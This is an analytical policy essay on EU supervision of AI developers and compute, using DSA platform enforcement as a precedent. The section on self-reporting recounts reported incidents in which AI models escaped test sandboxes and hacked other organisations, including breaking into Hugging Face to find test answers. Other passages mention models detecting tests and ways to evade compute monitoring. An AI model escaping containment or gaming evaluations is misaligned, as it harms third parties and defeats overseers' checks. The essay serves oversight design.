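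The main legal obstacle is the *Meroni* doctrine, named after a 1958 judgment, which limits how much discretion the EU's institutions can delegate to other bodies. Deciding whether a platform's measures are "reasonable, proportionate and effective" takes a lot of discretion. The obstacle may not be absolute, because the European Securities and Markets Authority, an EU agency, already supervises and fines credit rating agencies. Capital's *UE are peste 170 de legi pentru sectorul digital* mentions two practical objections, the cost of a new institution and the reluctance of Brussels and national governments to give up their powers. A transfer could also disrupt investigations just as the Commission's new recruits become experienced.

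The second step also has a weakness. An executive agency carries out tasks on the Commission's behalf, so the new body would stay close to the institution it was meant to be independent of until the treaties changed, which could take many years or never happen. Even a fully independent agency could not stop a foreign government from imposing tariffs in response to a fine. Its independence would make it harder for European politicians to bargain the fine away, but they would still have to accept the economic cost of the tariffs. A new regional inspectorate could avoid the difficult transfer by separating inspectors from trade negotiators in its founding treaty.

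### The contrast with Euratom

The Commission has a much older inspectorate under the Euratom Treaty. Operators must describe their nuclear installations to the Commission and keep records of their material. Under Article 81, the Commission's inspectors have access at all times to the places, data and people they need for their checks. If an operator resists, the Commission can ask the president of the Court of Justice for an order. For a breach, the Commission can withdraw the operator's nuclear material or, with the member state's agreement, place the operator under outside management for up to four months. Those penalties would be harder for a nuclear operator to treat as a business cost than a fine would be for a rich platform.

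Euratom's inspectors also belong to the Commission, but they visit declared facilities routinely, so a visit implies no suspicion and a trade negotiator has little to gain from postponing it. DSA officials have to single out a company before they open proceedings, which makes every case a possible diplomatic incident. Regular inspections of all large AI developers might protect inspectors from politics better than a new agency would. Euratom is weaker evidence for the second premise, because the reactors and fuel plants are inside the EU and their operators cannot move them abroad to avoid inspection.

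Euratom also cooperates with a global inspectorate, the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). Under a 1973 agreement, Euratom collects operators' accounts of their material and sends reports to the IAEA, which can make its own inspections. Since 1992 the two bodies have coordinated many of their visits and shared equipment, but the IAEA still draws its own conclusions. This arrangement reduces duplicate work and lets the IAEA notice if Euratom becomes too lenient towards its own members. Under the DSA, the Commission has no global body to report to, so the DSA's record is evidence about regional supervision but not about cooperation with a global inspectorate.

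## Inspecting AI models: what carries over from platforms

The European Commission now supervises AI developers as well as platforms. Since 2 August 2026, its AI Office has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules for general-purpose AI models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude. The fourth premise of the argument from precedent is that AI models resemble platforms in the respects that made the DSA's tools work. The first four months of enforcement provide some direct evidence on this, mostly from letters to companies and a few security incidents.

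### The powers over general-purpose models

The strictest duties fall on developers of models with systemic risk, which in the AI Act means roughly the most capable models. These developers must test their models, assess and reduce the risks, protect the models against theft and report serious incidents. In the European Commission's online edition of the Act, four articles let it check and enforce this:

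- Under *Article 91*, the Commission can demand the documents that the Act requires developers to keep, and any other information it needs to check compliance.
- Under *Article 92*, the AI Office can evaluate a model itself if that information is insufficient, or to investigate a systemic risk. It must first consult the AI Board, on which the member states sit. The Commission can demand access through a programming interface or by other means, including source code, and can appoint independent experts to do the testing.
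- Under *Article 93*, the Commission can request corrective measures, or ask a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. It can also make a developer's commitments binding.
- Under *Article 101*, it can fine a developer up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

In *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*, the Commission calls informal "technical compliance dialogues" its first tool of choice and says it may use these formal powers where dialogue is not enough.

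The AI Act's maximum fine is half the DSA's, but its maximum fine for obstruction is higher. Under the DSA, a platform that refuses to open its database risks a fine of up to 1% of turnover, while the breach it is hiding could cost it up to 6%. Under the AI Act, the maximum is 3% for both, so a developer has less to gain from hiding evidence. However, the Act sets no daily penalties for developers who continue to refuse. Article 101 mentions a "periodic penalty payment" in passing, but doesn't specify when the Commission may impose one or how large it may be.

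Article 93 also makes evaluations more important. On a literal reading, the Commission can ask a developer to reduce a systemic risk only after an evaluation has raised "serious and substantiated concern". It can ask for better documentation or for the withdrawal of a model without one. If the AI Office cannot carry out evaluations, it may therefore have no remedy between the mild one and the drastic one.

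### How much of a model officials can examine

Researchers usually distinguish three levels of access to a model. With black-box access, testers send the model inputs and read its outputs, as any customer can. Grey-box access also gives them some internal information, such as the probabilities the model assigns to possible next words, or a version of the model without safety filters. White-box access includes the weights, the numbers set during training that determine how the model behaves. Testers with the weights can study the model's internal computations or retrain it.

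The level of access can determine what a test proves. Suppose a tester asks a model for help with a cyberattack and it refuses. With black-box access, the tester may be unable to tell whether the model lacks the skill or a safeguard blocked the answer. With access to the weights, the tester can train the model to stop refusing, then repeat the request. This matters if someone might steal the model, because a thief could remove the refusals the same way.

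Testers also need documents and time. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) therefore treats access to the model, information about it and the time allowed for testing as separate matters. A tester who has the model's weights for less than a week may learn less than one who has a good programming interface for two months.

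The AI Act mentions only interfaces, source code and "further appropriate technical means". *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) is much more specific. It lets the European Commission demand the weights, access to the infrastructure that hosts the model, and the ability to inspect and change the system's state while testers interact with it. The Commission can also demand every level of access that the developer gives its own employees. It can set a minimum speed so that a developer can't meet the demand with an interface too slow to use.

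The Commission can also make the developer switch off any logging that would record what officials do with the model. Otherwise, the developer could see the officials' questions and train its next model to answer those questions well. Platforms present a similar problem, because a company that recognises a test account can show it a cleaner feed.

The independence rules for outside experts resemble the DSA's. The Commission must consider whether an expert shares owners, managers or staff with the developer, and whether the expert has had contracts with any developer in at least the previous 12 months. The equivalent period for experts in DSA investigations is 24 months. A strict reading of the AI rule could exclude many of the best testers, because their main customers are the developers.

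The implementing regulation's provision on interim measures may not survive a court challenge. It allows such measures, including keeping a model off the market, before proceedings have begun if there is an urgent risk of serious damage. Articles 91 to 93 and 101 of the AI Act do not mention interim measures. TikTok and Meta won their cases about the supervisory fee because the Commission had set an essential part of the fee in the wrong kind of legal act, and an AI developer could try a similar argument.

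### Premises, records and audits

Articles 91 to 93 of the AI Act do not let officials enter a developer's offices. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the AI Omnibus, added on-site inspection to the Act in July 2026, but only for certain AI systems, not models. A system is the finished product, such as a chatbot with its interface, filters and tools, while the model is the component that generates the answers. The new powers cover systems whose provider, or another company in its group, also developed the model, and systems that are, or are part of, a very large platform. There are exceptions, such as systems used by the police.

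The table compares the Commission's powers under the two laws.

| | Very large platforms (DSA) | General-purpose models (AI Act) | AI systems under the AI Office (AI Act) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Documents and answers | From the company and other businesses | From the developer | From the provider, and from the user if in the same group |
| Technical access | Databases and algorithms | Interfaces, code and weights | The system, with explanations |
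| Entry to premises | Yes, in the EU | No | Yes, in the EU |
| Retention orders | Yes | No | Yes |
| Daily penalties | Up to 5% of daily turnover, but not for every order | No rate or grounds set | Up to 5% of daily turnover |
| Maximum fine | 6% of turnover | 3% or €15 million | 3% or €15 million for most breaches, more for banned practices |
| Yearly independent audit | Yes | No | No |

The distinction between models and systems is hard to maintain in practice. The same engineers may work on both, and officials who inspect an office because of a chatbot may find documents about the model. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 75a*, which reproduces the new provision, says that officials may use what they collect only for the purposes of the AI Act. Those purposes include enforcing the rules on models, so evidence from a chatbot inspection might support a case about the model. But the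 developer would probably object if the chatbot inspection looked like a pretext. For now, officials also have few rules to check systems against, because the AI Omnibus postponed most duties for high-risk systems until December 2027 or later, as the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* explains.

The lack of retention orders for models is probably more serious than the lack of inspections. A developer may replace a model every few months, and an investigation that begins after an incident needs the old version and its logs. The Commission can request these under Article 91 of the AI Act, but Articles 91 to 93 do not let it order the developer to preserve them in advance. A regional inspectorate could avoid this gap by copying Article 72 of the DSA.

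Article 91 of the AI Act lets the Commission request information only from a model's developer. Under the DSA, it can also question other businesses that may have relevant information, including auditors. AI developers often hire outside firms to test their models, and those firms may have the best record of what went wrong.

The AI Act requires no yearly independent audit of a model or its developer. The nearest equivalent is in the EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI, which developers can follow to show that they comply with the Act. Developers that sign its safety chapter agree to let independent evaluators test their most capable models, with some exceptions. These evaluators examine what a model can do and how well its safeguards work. An auditor under Article 37 of the DSA instead checks whether the company has met each of its legal duties. The auditor reports its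 conclusions to the company, which must publish the report. An AI developer could therefore do very well in a model evaluation without any independent check on whether it reports incidents on time.

*Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026) lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI among the signatories. Elon Musk's AI company signed only the safety chapter, and Meta did not sign. Meta must still comply with the Act but can choose another way to do so.

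### The first requests for information

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information three weeks after its powers took effect. Mondaq dates them to 29 August 2026, but Mätzler gives 24 August in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. The earlier date is more plausible because Borak (2026) reported on the requests on 26 August in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*.

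Some of the requests concerned safety and went to leading developers that the Commission did not name. According to Nemko Digital's *EU AI Act enforcement starts with AI lab security requests*, the Commission asked how developers would stop people or other AI systems from stealing a model. It also asked what access outside evaluators received, what developers did about the evaluators' recommendations, and how they monitored a model after release. The question about recommendations is useful because X's rejection of its auditor's advice showed that a finding achieves little if the company can ignore it.

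The other requests went to more than 30 companies that had neither published the required summary of their training data nor joined the informal dialogues. This is routine supervision, but it quickly reached many firms in the United States, Europe and Asia. The AI Office headed the letters "Simple request for information". Under the DSA, a company can leave such a letter unanswered without risking a fine, but Article 101 of the AI Act allows a fine for failing to comply with an Article 91 request.

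In October, the Commission then contacted OpenAI and Anthropic about several incidents in which their models had broken into other organisations' systems, and it sent further questions on 6 November. It received replies on 24 November, according to KultureGeek's *L’Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic après les piratages*. Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reports that the Commission plans to open formal proceedings against both companies in December or January. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the Commission was still assessing the replies on 6 December.

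The Commission got answers from two American companies within weeks, which gives the second premise some support. But both had signed the code of practice and had already disclosed the incidents, so they had little reason to refuse. A Commission spokesperson told Bloomberg that the Commission had "only sent requests for information". Asking one of the companies for the weights of an unreleased model would test the premise better.

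### What self-reporting missed

The first incident began on 9 July 2026 during an OpenAI test, according to Hardwareluxx's *Hugging-Face-Hack*. The models were supposed to exploit software flaws inside a closed environment, but they used a previously unknown flaw to reach the internet. They then broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, to look for the solutions to their test. Hugging Face later reconstructed about 17,600 of their actions.

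Anthropic then searched the records of more than 140,000 of its test runs and found three cases in which Claude models had entered other organisations' systems. Its testing partner, Irregular, had misconfigured the test environment, leaving it connected to the internet. The models got in through weak passwords and unprotected services, so the attacks were less sophisticated than the one on Hugging Face.

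Accounts differ on how the Commission learned about such incidents. ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026) reports that Henna Virkkunen, the technology commissioner, said OpenAI and Anthropic had reported the incidents, as the AI Act requires. But she also said that the Commission had learned of some cases from the press and lacked an overall picture. According to a Euronews report cited by Hardwareluxx, the Commission considered the companies' voluntary disclosures inadequate. None of these accounts shows how the Commission first heard about the Hugging Face incident.

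These accounts can all be true, because a company might send a report on time that leaves out most of what officials need, and journalists might hear of another case first. The Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic in November how many incidents there had been and which had affected Europe, so the earlier reports evidently lacked this information.

A more basic problem with self-reporting, which Virkkunen also raised, is that companies sometimes do not know what their agents are doing, so even an honest developer can fail to report an incident. Anthropic apparently found its three cases only because OpenAI's incident prompted it to look. This is less of a problem with platforms, because users, researchers and competitors can see much of what happens on them. The victim in OpenAI's case was a technology company that could reconstruct the attack, but a small business with weak passwords might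 never have known it had been attacked.

An inspector checking a random sample of runs, as auditors do with moderation decisions, would probably have missed Anthropic's cases. There were three in 140,000 runs, so a sample of 1,000 would have had about a 2% chance of including even one. Inspectors would need the complete logs and software to search them, or the right to make the developer search and explain how it did so. Self-reporting is still worth requiring because it takes little effort, but a regional inspectorate should treat a lack of reports as weak evidence that nothing happened.

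It is also unclear whether the AI Act covers these incidents. The Act generally exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, but not testing in real-world conditions. Constantin (2026) reports in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* that lawyers have disputed the Act's reach over the incidents. A Commission official quoted in Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* said that the rules do not apply during testing but do once a model leaves the test environment and affects the EU market.

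The official's interpretation is sensible as policy, since the owner of a hacked website suffers the same harm whether or not the model was on sale, but it is less certain as law. Also, if the rules begin to apply only when a model escapes, the AI Office cannot inspect the test environment beforehand, when an inspection could prevent the escape. The Commission has a better argument if it can show that the incidents reveal poor risk assessment for models already on the market. Even that argument might not cover every model, because those released before 2 August 2025 have a longer transition period, which WSGR Data Advisor's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026) advises developers to check.

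### Staff and outside experts

Reports of the AI Office's size give several similar numbers. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) puts the evaluation unit at 36 people. Two days later, a Commission official told Soares that the AI safety team had 38 people and the regulation and compliance team had 34, out of 145 in the whole office. The 36 and 38 are probably slightly different counts of the same unit. The Commission has also proposed 38 enforcement posts in addition to the existing staff. These posts depend on the EU's 2027 budget, and the AI Office did not yet have them when it received its powers.

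The safety and compliance teams together have 72 people, about half the staff that the DSA enforcement team had in 2025. Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, a non-profit, told Soares that the AI Office should concentrate on the few developers of the most capable models. That seems right, and it would give the AI Office more people per company than ECAT has had per platform. But evaluating a model for dangerous capabilities takes rare skills, and the developers pay much better than the AI Office does.

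The AI Office also depends more on the general EU budget, because very large platforms pay a yearly fee for their supervision under the DSA and the AI Act has no such fee for model developers. The AI Omnibus lets the AI Office recover its costs from the provider of an AI system that broke the rules, but the office can't use that money to hire engineers before the investigation. A regional inspectorate could plan more easily with a yearly fee like the DSA's.

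A scientific panel of 60 independent experts gives the AI Office more technical expertise. The panel can send a "qualified alert" about a systemic risk, which can lead to an evaluation, and can ask the Commission to request information from a developer. The Commission can also appoint panel members as evaluators without a separate selection procedure. The DSA gives ECAT no comparable right to start a case.

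Virkkunen convened the panel on 9 October to discuss the incidents, and Punto Informatico reports that the AI Office followed the panel's advice in questioning OpenAI and Anthropic. The panel can therefore act within weeks when the Commission asks it to. It is less clear that the panel can find a risk that the companies and the press have missed, because its members also need access to non-public information for that.

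ECAT's contribution to this work seems indirect. The European Commission has said that its Joint Research Centre, to which ECAT belongs, is researching how to decide which models pose a systemic risk. This helps the AI Office choose whom to supervise, but it is not the same as testing models. If the Commission lent ECAT's staff to the AI Office for model evaluations, their experience with test design would be useful. But ECAT has only a few dozen people, so lending any of them would leave fewer to work on platforms.

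### ChatGPT and Grok under both laws

Some AI services are also subject to the DSA. In August 2026 the Commission designated ChatGPT as a very large search engine. From January 2027 OpenAI must assess the service's systemic risks every year, pay for an independent audit and give researchers access to data. If OpenAI follows the first platforms' timetable, its first audit will cover 2027 and the public will see it in 2028.

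A DSA audit gives an AI service much of the independent scrutiny that the AI Act does not require. Auditors have a legal right of access to data, test environments and staff, while an evaluator under the code of practice depends largely on what the developer agrees to provide. For example, an auditor could ask OpenAI how ChatGPT responds to teenagers who mention self-harm, how often such conversations occur and what the company's own tests found. But the audit covers only the service, so the auditor would have no obvious reason to examine an unreleased model that attacks another company during a test.

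The audit may also have the same problems as the platform audits, since OpenAI will choose and pay the auditor under the same rules. Auditors will have even fewer established benchmarks for a chatbot than they had for the first audits of social networks.

The AI Omnibus is meant to coordinate the DSA and the AI Act. Under its recital 32, the DSA's risk assessments, countermeasures and audits are the "first point of entry" for assessing an AI system that is part of a very large platform or search engine. The AI Office can still investigate breaches of the AI Act, but officials may use information obtained under one law to enforce the other only if the company agrees. The Commission could therefore learn something important about ChatGPT from a DSA audit and have to request it again under the AI Act, though officials would then know more precisely what to ask for.

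Grok, the chatbot built into X, came under the DSA because X was already a very large platform, so the Commission did not need to designate Grok separately. On 26 January 2026, the Commission opened an investigation into whether X had properly assessed and reduced the risks of Grok's features before introducing them in the EU. One concern was that people could use Grok to create and spread sexual images of real people, possibly including children. The Commission also extended its older case against X to cover the use of Grok in the recommender system. Neither the new investigation nor the extension had led to a fine by early December 2026.

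The Commission can investigate Grok with tools it already has. Anyone with an account can test whether Grok produces a forbidden image, and officials can demand X's risk assessment and compare it with the results. The Commission used a similar method in the Temu case. Since 2 December 2026, the AI Act has also banned AI systems that foreseeably produce such images and lack adequate safeguards. Because Grok is part of X, the AI Office could enforce that ban with the new on-site inspection powers.

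### How far models resemble platforms

Inspectors have to test both models and platforms, because reading the code reveals little about how they behave. The skill of matching a test to a question therefore carries over from platforms to models.

Models are even easier to test in one respect. A recommender system depends on live users and changing data, so two tests in the same week can give different results. A model with fixed weights does not change between tests, and inspectors can give two versions the same 10,000 questions without affecting any real user. The advantage is smaller for agents, whose behaviour also depends on the tools and websites they can reach. According to ECO, two models in OpenAI's incident generated more than 700 agents that worked together. Testing each model alone might not have revealed that risk.

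Like platforms, AI developers also hold most of the evidence, including training records, internal test results and logs of customer activity. The Commission got more useful answers from platforms when it had first made its own measurements from outside. It can do the same with a released model, but not with one that only the developer's staff can use.

Standards are as unsettled for models as for platforms. Neither law says how much risk is acceptable, and under the code of practice developers largely set their own thresholds. A developer that promises extra safeguards once a model can "significantly" help an attacker has a lot of room to decide when that is. An evaluator who accepts the developer's definition makes the same mistake as an auditor who accepts that 72 hours is fast enough.

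The most important difference is the timing of harm. The DSA's strictest duties begin only once a service has many users, but an AI model can cause harm earlier, as the attack on Hugging Face did during the test. The AI Act partly allows for this by requiring developers to notify the Commission when they know they are developing one of the most advanced models, regardless of how many users it has. But notification is of limited use if the AI Office cannot then enforce rules on testing, and lawyers dispute whether it can.

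Leaked weights also pose a greater security risk than leaked platform code. Somebody who obtained a model's weights, and had enough computers, could run the whole model and remove its safeguards, whereas a competitor that obtained Facebook's ranking code would still need Facebook's users and data. Developers therefore have a good reason not to send copies of the weights to Brussels, and inspectors should usually work on the developer's machines.

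But then the inspectors have to trust that the developer has given them the right model. They could compare its answers with those of the public service, or compare digital fingerprints of the two models' weights. Neither check is complete if the developer controls both machines, and the AI Act does not let officials enter the developer's building to investigate a model.

A test can also lose value if the model recognises it and behaves differently from how it would in ordinary use.

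The fourth premise is therefore fairly strong for AI services that the public already uses. Grok and ChatGPT have users, visible outputs and a company that must assess their risks, so the DSA's methods need only moderate changes. The premise is much weaker for models still in the laboratory. Inspectors would need earlier access than any platform supervisor has had, better security, and tests that work even if the model changes its behaviour when it might be observed.

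### Proposals for auditing AI developers

Several researchers have proposed audits that would cover the developer as well as the model. Homewood, Williams and colleagues (2025), in *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks*, suggest having an outside reviewer check whether a developer follows its own published safety framework. This would have been useful in cases where a company promised a safeguard and did not apply it. It would not help if the promise was too weak. Platform audits have the same limitation when auditors rely on the platform's benchmarks.

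AVERI, a non-profit institute founded by the former OpenAI researcher Miles Brundage, proposes more ambitious audits. In *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), Brundage and colleagues call for auditors to verify developers' claims about safety and security and judge their practices against outside standards. The auditors would need secure access to information that developers do not publish. The paper defines four "AI Assurance Levels" for how much confidence an audit justifies. The lowest covers an audit of particular systems over a limited period, and the highest requires continuous verification that would still work if the developer tried to deceive the auditors.

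Assurance levels would improve on the opinions DSA auditors give, because readers cannot tell from a "positive" conclusion on a platform whether the auditor ran an experiment or read a policy document. The levels would also prevent a developer from presenting a short test through a public interface as equivalent to months of work with internal records and staff. The highest level would suit an agreement between governments that do not trust each other, although that level would be much harder to reach.

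Better assurance levels do not prevent audit capture or give auditors the right skills. The large accounting firms that dominate DSA audits know how to check records. The small organisations that test AI models know the technology, but they often depend on a few developers for access and income. An audit of a developer would probably need both record-checking and technical skills.

A law could require developers to reach a certain assurance level and let the regulator appoint the auditors. The AI Act does not do this, but Article 92 would allow the Commission to try part of it on a small scale. The Commission can already choose independent experts without consulting the developer, give them access to a model and tell them what to investigate.

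## Inspecting computing power: what platform supervision does not supply

Inspectors who test a model on its developer's machines have to trust that they are testing the right one. Evidence about the machines could reduce their need for trust, because a developer that secretly trained a larger model must have used chips, electricity and time to do it. Inspecting compute means establishing how many AI chips exist, where they are, and what people used them for. The Commission has had little practice at this under the DSA, and none of its three fines under that law depended on counting a company's hardware.

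### Why this is closer to stocktaking

ECAT's methods, such as test accounts and A/B tests, suit its task of studying how systems behave, but they can't show what a chip has been used for. The same chip can train a language model or simulate the weather, and it looks the same after either job. The inspector has to compare the chips a company declares with the chips in the building, then account for their working time.

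*Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025) explains why accounting for compute can work. The amount of compute is finite and largely known, so every chip-hour that inspectors can match to a permitted job leaves less for a forbidden one. But the accounting has to be thorough. If a region has 100,000 chips and inspectors can explain 97% of their working time, the remaining 3% equals 3,000 chips running non-stop, enough to train a model above the AI Act's threshold in about 100 days.

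Euratom's inspectors do similar accounting with nuclear material. *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance* (Krawec, 2026) assesses what each of the IAEA's tools could offer for AI. The comparison is weakest for checking how computing power is used, because nuclear work can leave physical traces for inspectors to sample, whereas a computation leaves mostly digital records, which the operator can delete.

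### The 10²⁵ threshold and who checks it

The AI Act already depends on a measure of compute. Under *Article 51* (European Commission), a model is presumed to have high-impact capabilities, and so to pose systemic risk, if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. The developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing that threshold or learning that it will, under *Article 52* (European Commission). Developers can know this before training ends because they reserve compute in advance, according to a recital reproduced by Mishcon de Reya. The developer may argue that its model is an exception. The Commission can also designate a model that nobody notified it about, but it has to find out about the model first.

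The figure comes from the developer. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, finds that the EU, like the United States and Britain, has no independent technical means of verifying it. Guidelines that the European Commission (2025) issued describe two ways to estimate training compute:

- **From the hardware:** multiply the number of chips by the time they ran and the useful operations each performed per second.
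- **From the architecture:** for an ordinary language model, multiply the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers in the model) by the number of tokens (fragments of text) in training, then by about six.

PPC Land's *EU clarifies AI model thresholds in new regulatory guidelines* quotes an example that fits the second formula, a model with 3.8 billion parameters that took 7.5 × 10²² operations to train on 3.3 trillion tokens. According to Mondaq's *European Commission issues guidelines for providers of general purpose AI models*, developers must record how they made their estimate. An inspector could ask for both calculations, so that a developer hiding a large run would have to falsify two sets of records consistently. The architecture method is less reliable for unusual designs, and *Training compute thresholds*, a study for the EU, calls for standardised methods.

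### A worked example

A chip that performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations per second performs about 3.5 × 10¹⁹ a day. At that rate, 10²⁵ operations would take roughly 290,000 chip-days, or 2,900 chips running for 100 days.

The assumed speed is realistic. In another example from the guidelines, also quoted by PPC Land, training on Nvidia's H100 chips took 370,000 chip-hours and 6.5 × 10²³ operations, or about 4.9 × 10¹⁴ operations per second per chip. At that speed, 2,400 chips would cross the threshold in 100 days.

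A run of this size is small by current standards. The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026) reports an estimate by the research group Epoch AI that the world's AI chips equalled more than 15 million H100s and needed over 10 gigawatts. On those figures, 2,900 chips are about one in 5,000 and draw some 2 megawatts. An inspectorate could check a developer's figure against several kinds of evidence:

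- **Invoices.** The run takes about 7 million chip-hours. If a cloud company charged €2 an hour (an invented price), somebody paid it €14 million.
- **Job logs.** The software that assigns work to chips records which chips ran which job, and for how long.
- **Electricity meters.** Two megawatts for 100 days is almost 5 gigawatt-hours. A site that used much less cannot have hosted the whole run on such chips.
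- **A visit.** Inspectors can count the chips and check their type, but they cannot see what the chips were doing three months earlier.

Such checks would catch a developer that reported a tenth of its real compute, but they would not settle a close case. If inspectors knew the exact number of chip-days but could only place the useful speed between 3 and 5 × 10¹⁴, their estimate would run from 7.5 × 10²⁴ to 1.25 × 10²⁵, on both sides of the threshold. They would need the developer's performance records to narrow the estimate.

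The threshold itself is becoming outdated. *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reported in April that tens of models would probably pass it within months and that the Commission had not committed to an update. Erben and colleagues recommended raising it to 10²⁶, according to Ansari. A run of that size would need 29,000 chips for 100 days, which is much harder to hide. But developers can get around any limit on training compute by improving an existing model with a smaller run, transferring abilities from a larger model, or using more compute when the model answers questions.

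### From snapshots on chips to network taps

Much of the later work builds on *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023), which proposed that chips occasionally save a snapshot of the model weights held in their memory. The developer would keep enough information about each training run to prove how those weights were produced, and governments would track the supply of chips so that nobody could secretly stockpile them.

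Random inspection suits this idea because a large training run has to use many chips. If 2,900 of a region's 100,000 chips are working on an undeclared run, a random sample of 100 has about a 95% chance of including at least one of them. But the sample proves nothing unless the chips keep trustworthy snapshots, and Harack and colleagues note that the necessary hardware features were not available in 2025.

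*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2025) also considers simpler measures. Inspectors could jointly monitor the entrances of a data centre, as American and Soviet inspectors were to do at missile sites under the START treaty, and install their own cameras to see whether anyone adds, removes or modifies chips. Data centres already have fences and cameras, so the paper rates entrance monitoring as highly feasible within two years.

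Ansari has since rated 20 mechanisms by their readiness. The table shows the ones most relevant to a regional inspectorate.

| Method | What it could establish | Readiness (Ansari) | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cloud billing records | Who used how many chips, and for how long | Usable now | Omits chips that a developer owns, and runs split between cloud companies |
| Site visits | Whether the declared chips are there | Usable now | Too slow for continuous checks |
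| Power monitoring | Roughly how much hardware is running | Usable now for coarse detection | Does not identify the computation |
| Chip registry | Who owns each chip | Near-term | Misses chips that never entered it |
| Location checks | Roughly where a chip is | Near-term in software | Secure hardware versions need research |
| Verifiable training logs | How a developer trained a model | Needs research | No efficient, provably secure method yet |
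| Counters on the chip | How many operations it performed | Needs research | Years before enough new chips are in use |

The methods an inspectorate could use soonest mostly concern the number and location of chips. Evidence of what the chips computed will take longer to obtain, unless the inspectorate relies on the operator's own records. Nvidia's H100 already has operation counters, but engineers designed them for finding faults, and a determined operator could tamper with them. Ansari cites an estimate of 18 months to four years to develop secure counters, plus four more years for chips containing them to spread.

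Location checks use the speed of light to limit how far away a chip can be. A server sends the chip a coded challenge, which the chip signs with a secret key and returns. If the reply arrives 10 milliseconds after the challenge was sent, the chip is at most 1,500 kilometres away, because light covers 3,000 kilometres in that time and the signal has to travel both ways. Delaying the reply can only make the chip seem farther away. Ansari cites an estimate that a network of several dozen servers would cost less than $1 million over several years, which almost any group of states could afford. The method fails if somebody copies the key from the chip.

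The evidence on power and workload data is mixed. Ansari reports that software could recognise AI training with 95% accuracy from measurements such as power use and network traffic. Harack and colleagues say that nobody can yet classify workloads reliably, even when the operator hides nothing. Even 95% accuracy would produce mostly false alarms if few jobs were AI training. Suppose a data centre runs 1,000 large jobs and ten are AI training. If the software is right 95% of the time for both kinds of job, it will flag nine or ten of the training jobs and about 50 others. Inspectors could use the flags to decide which logs to request, but a flag alone would be weak grounds for an accusation.

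*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) examines ways to check what chips are doing without replacing them. Its scope, thousands of chips for several months, matches the worked example. Inspectors would need to check both that declared uses are what the developer claims and that there are no undeclared uses. For the first check, they could attach taps to the cables between chips and compare the traffic with the declared job. For the second, power sensors could help show whether the declared jobs account for all of the site's activity. Both devices could work with existing chips, but Baker, Kulp and colleagues list unsolved problems with each and expect that operators could evade them until more research is done. Whistleblower programmes and staff interviews need no new technology, so an inspectorate could start with those.

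Secrecy is another obstacle, because the traffic between chips can expose the model. Harack (2026), in *AI Verification*, suggests starting with confidential computing, a feature of some recent chips. It lets a developer run an agreed test on secret data and prove which test it ran, while the inspector sees only the result. Harack thinks this is probably good enough for commercial models but not for state secrets, because the United States or China might break it. A regional body that supervises companies would mostly inspect commercial models, the easier case. However, Ansari found that existing implementations did not yet cover many chips working together, which is how developers train large models.

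How soon governments could verify rules on data-centre computations depends on political effort. Harack and colleagues judge that they could not yet do so in 2025, but could after about five years of serious work. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty, would require continuous verification at declared sites, and operators would have to switch off their chips where inspectors could not rule out forbidden use. This would avoid some of the wait, because it is much easier to check that a chip is off than to find out what it is computing, but few governments would accept such a shutdown at a commercial data centre.

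### What the EU already knows about its data centres

The EU has a reporting system for data centres, although it built the system to save energy. Under the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/1364* (2024), the operator of any data centre with at least 500 kilowatts of installed computing equipment must report once a year to a European database. The report includes:

- the owner, the operator and the municipality or similar local area;
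- the power rating of the equipment and the energy it used over the year;
- the capacity of the servers and storage;
- the volume of data that entered and left.

The Commission can see the reports for individual sites but must keep them confidential, and the public gets only national and EU totals. A European Commission (2026) draft would use the data to give data centres energy labels.

The most useful part for an inspector of compute is the list of sites and their owners. An inspector would have reason to ask about a site whose power rating triples in a year. But the operator does not have to report how many AI chips it has, who rents them or whether anyone trained a large model. The measure of server capacity is a poor substitute, because operators can estimate it from the model numbers of their ordinary processors.

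Yearly energy totals are also too coarse. A site that draws 10 megawatts all year uses about 88 gigawatt-hours, and the run in the example would account for about 5% of that. A developer could also split the run across four sites of 725 chips each. Each site would draw about 480 kilowatts, just below the reporting threshold. Splitting a run this way might reduce efficiency somewhat, but Harack and colleagues deliberately assume the loss will be small.

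The EU could add questions about the number and type of AI chips to the form with fairly little extra work, since operators already fill it in. It would also have to say whether the AI Office may use the answers, because the regulation is about energy and promises confidentiality.

### Legal tools that would transfer

The fourth premise, that compute resembles platforms in the relevant respects, mostly holds for the legal tools. A retention order could require a cloud company to keep its job logs and invoices, and a developer to keep intermediate versions of a model. Officials with the power to demand explanations could ask how a developer arrived at 8 × 10²⁴ operations and which performance figure it assumed. Outside experts could help, though the inspectorate would need electrical and chip engineers more than specialists in recommender systems.

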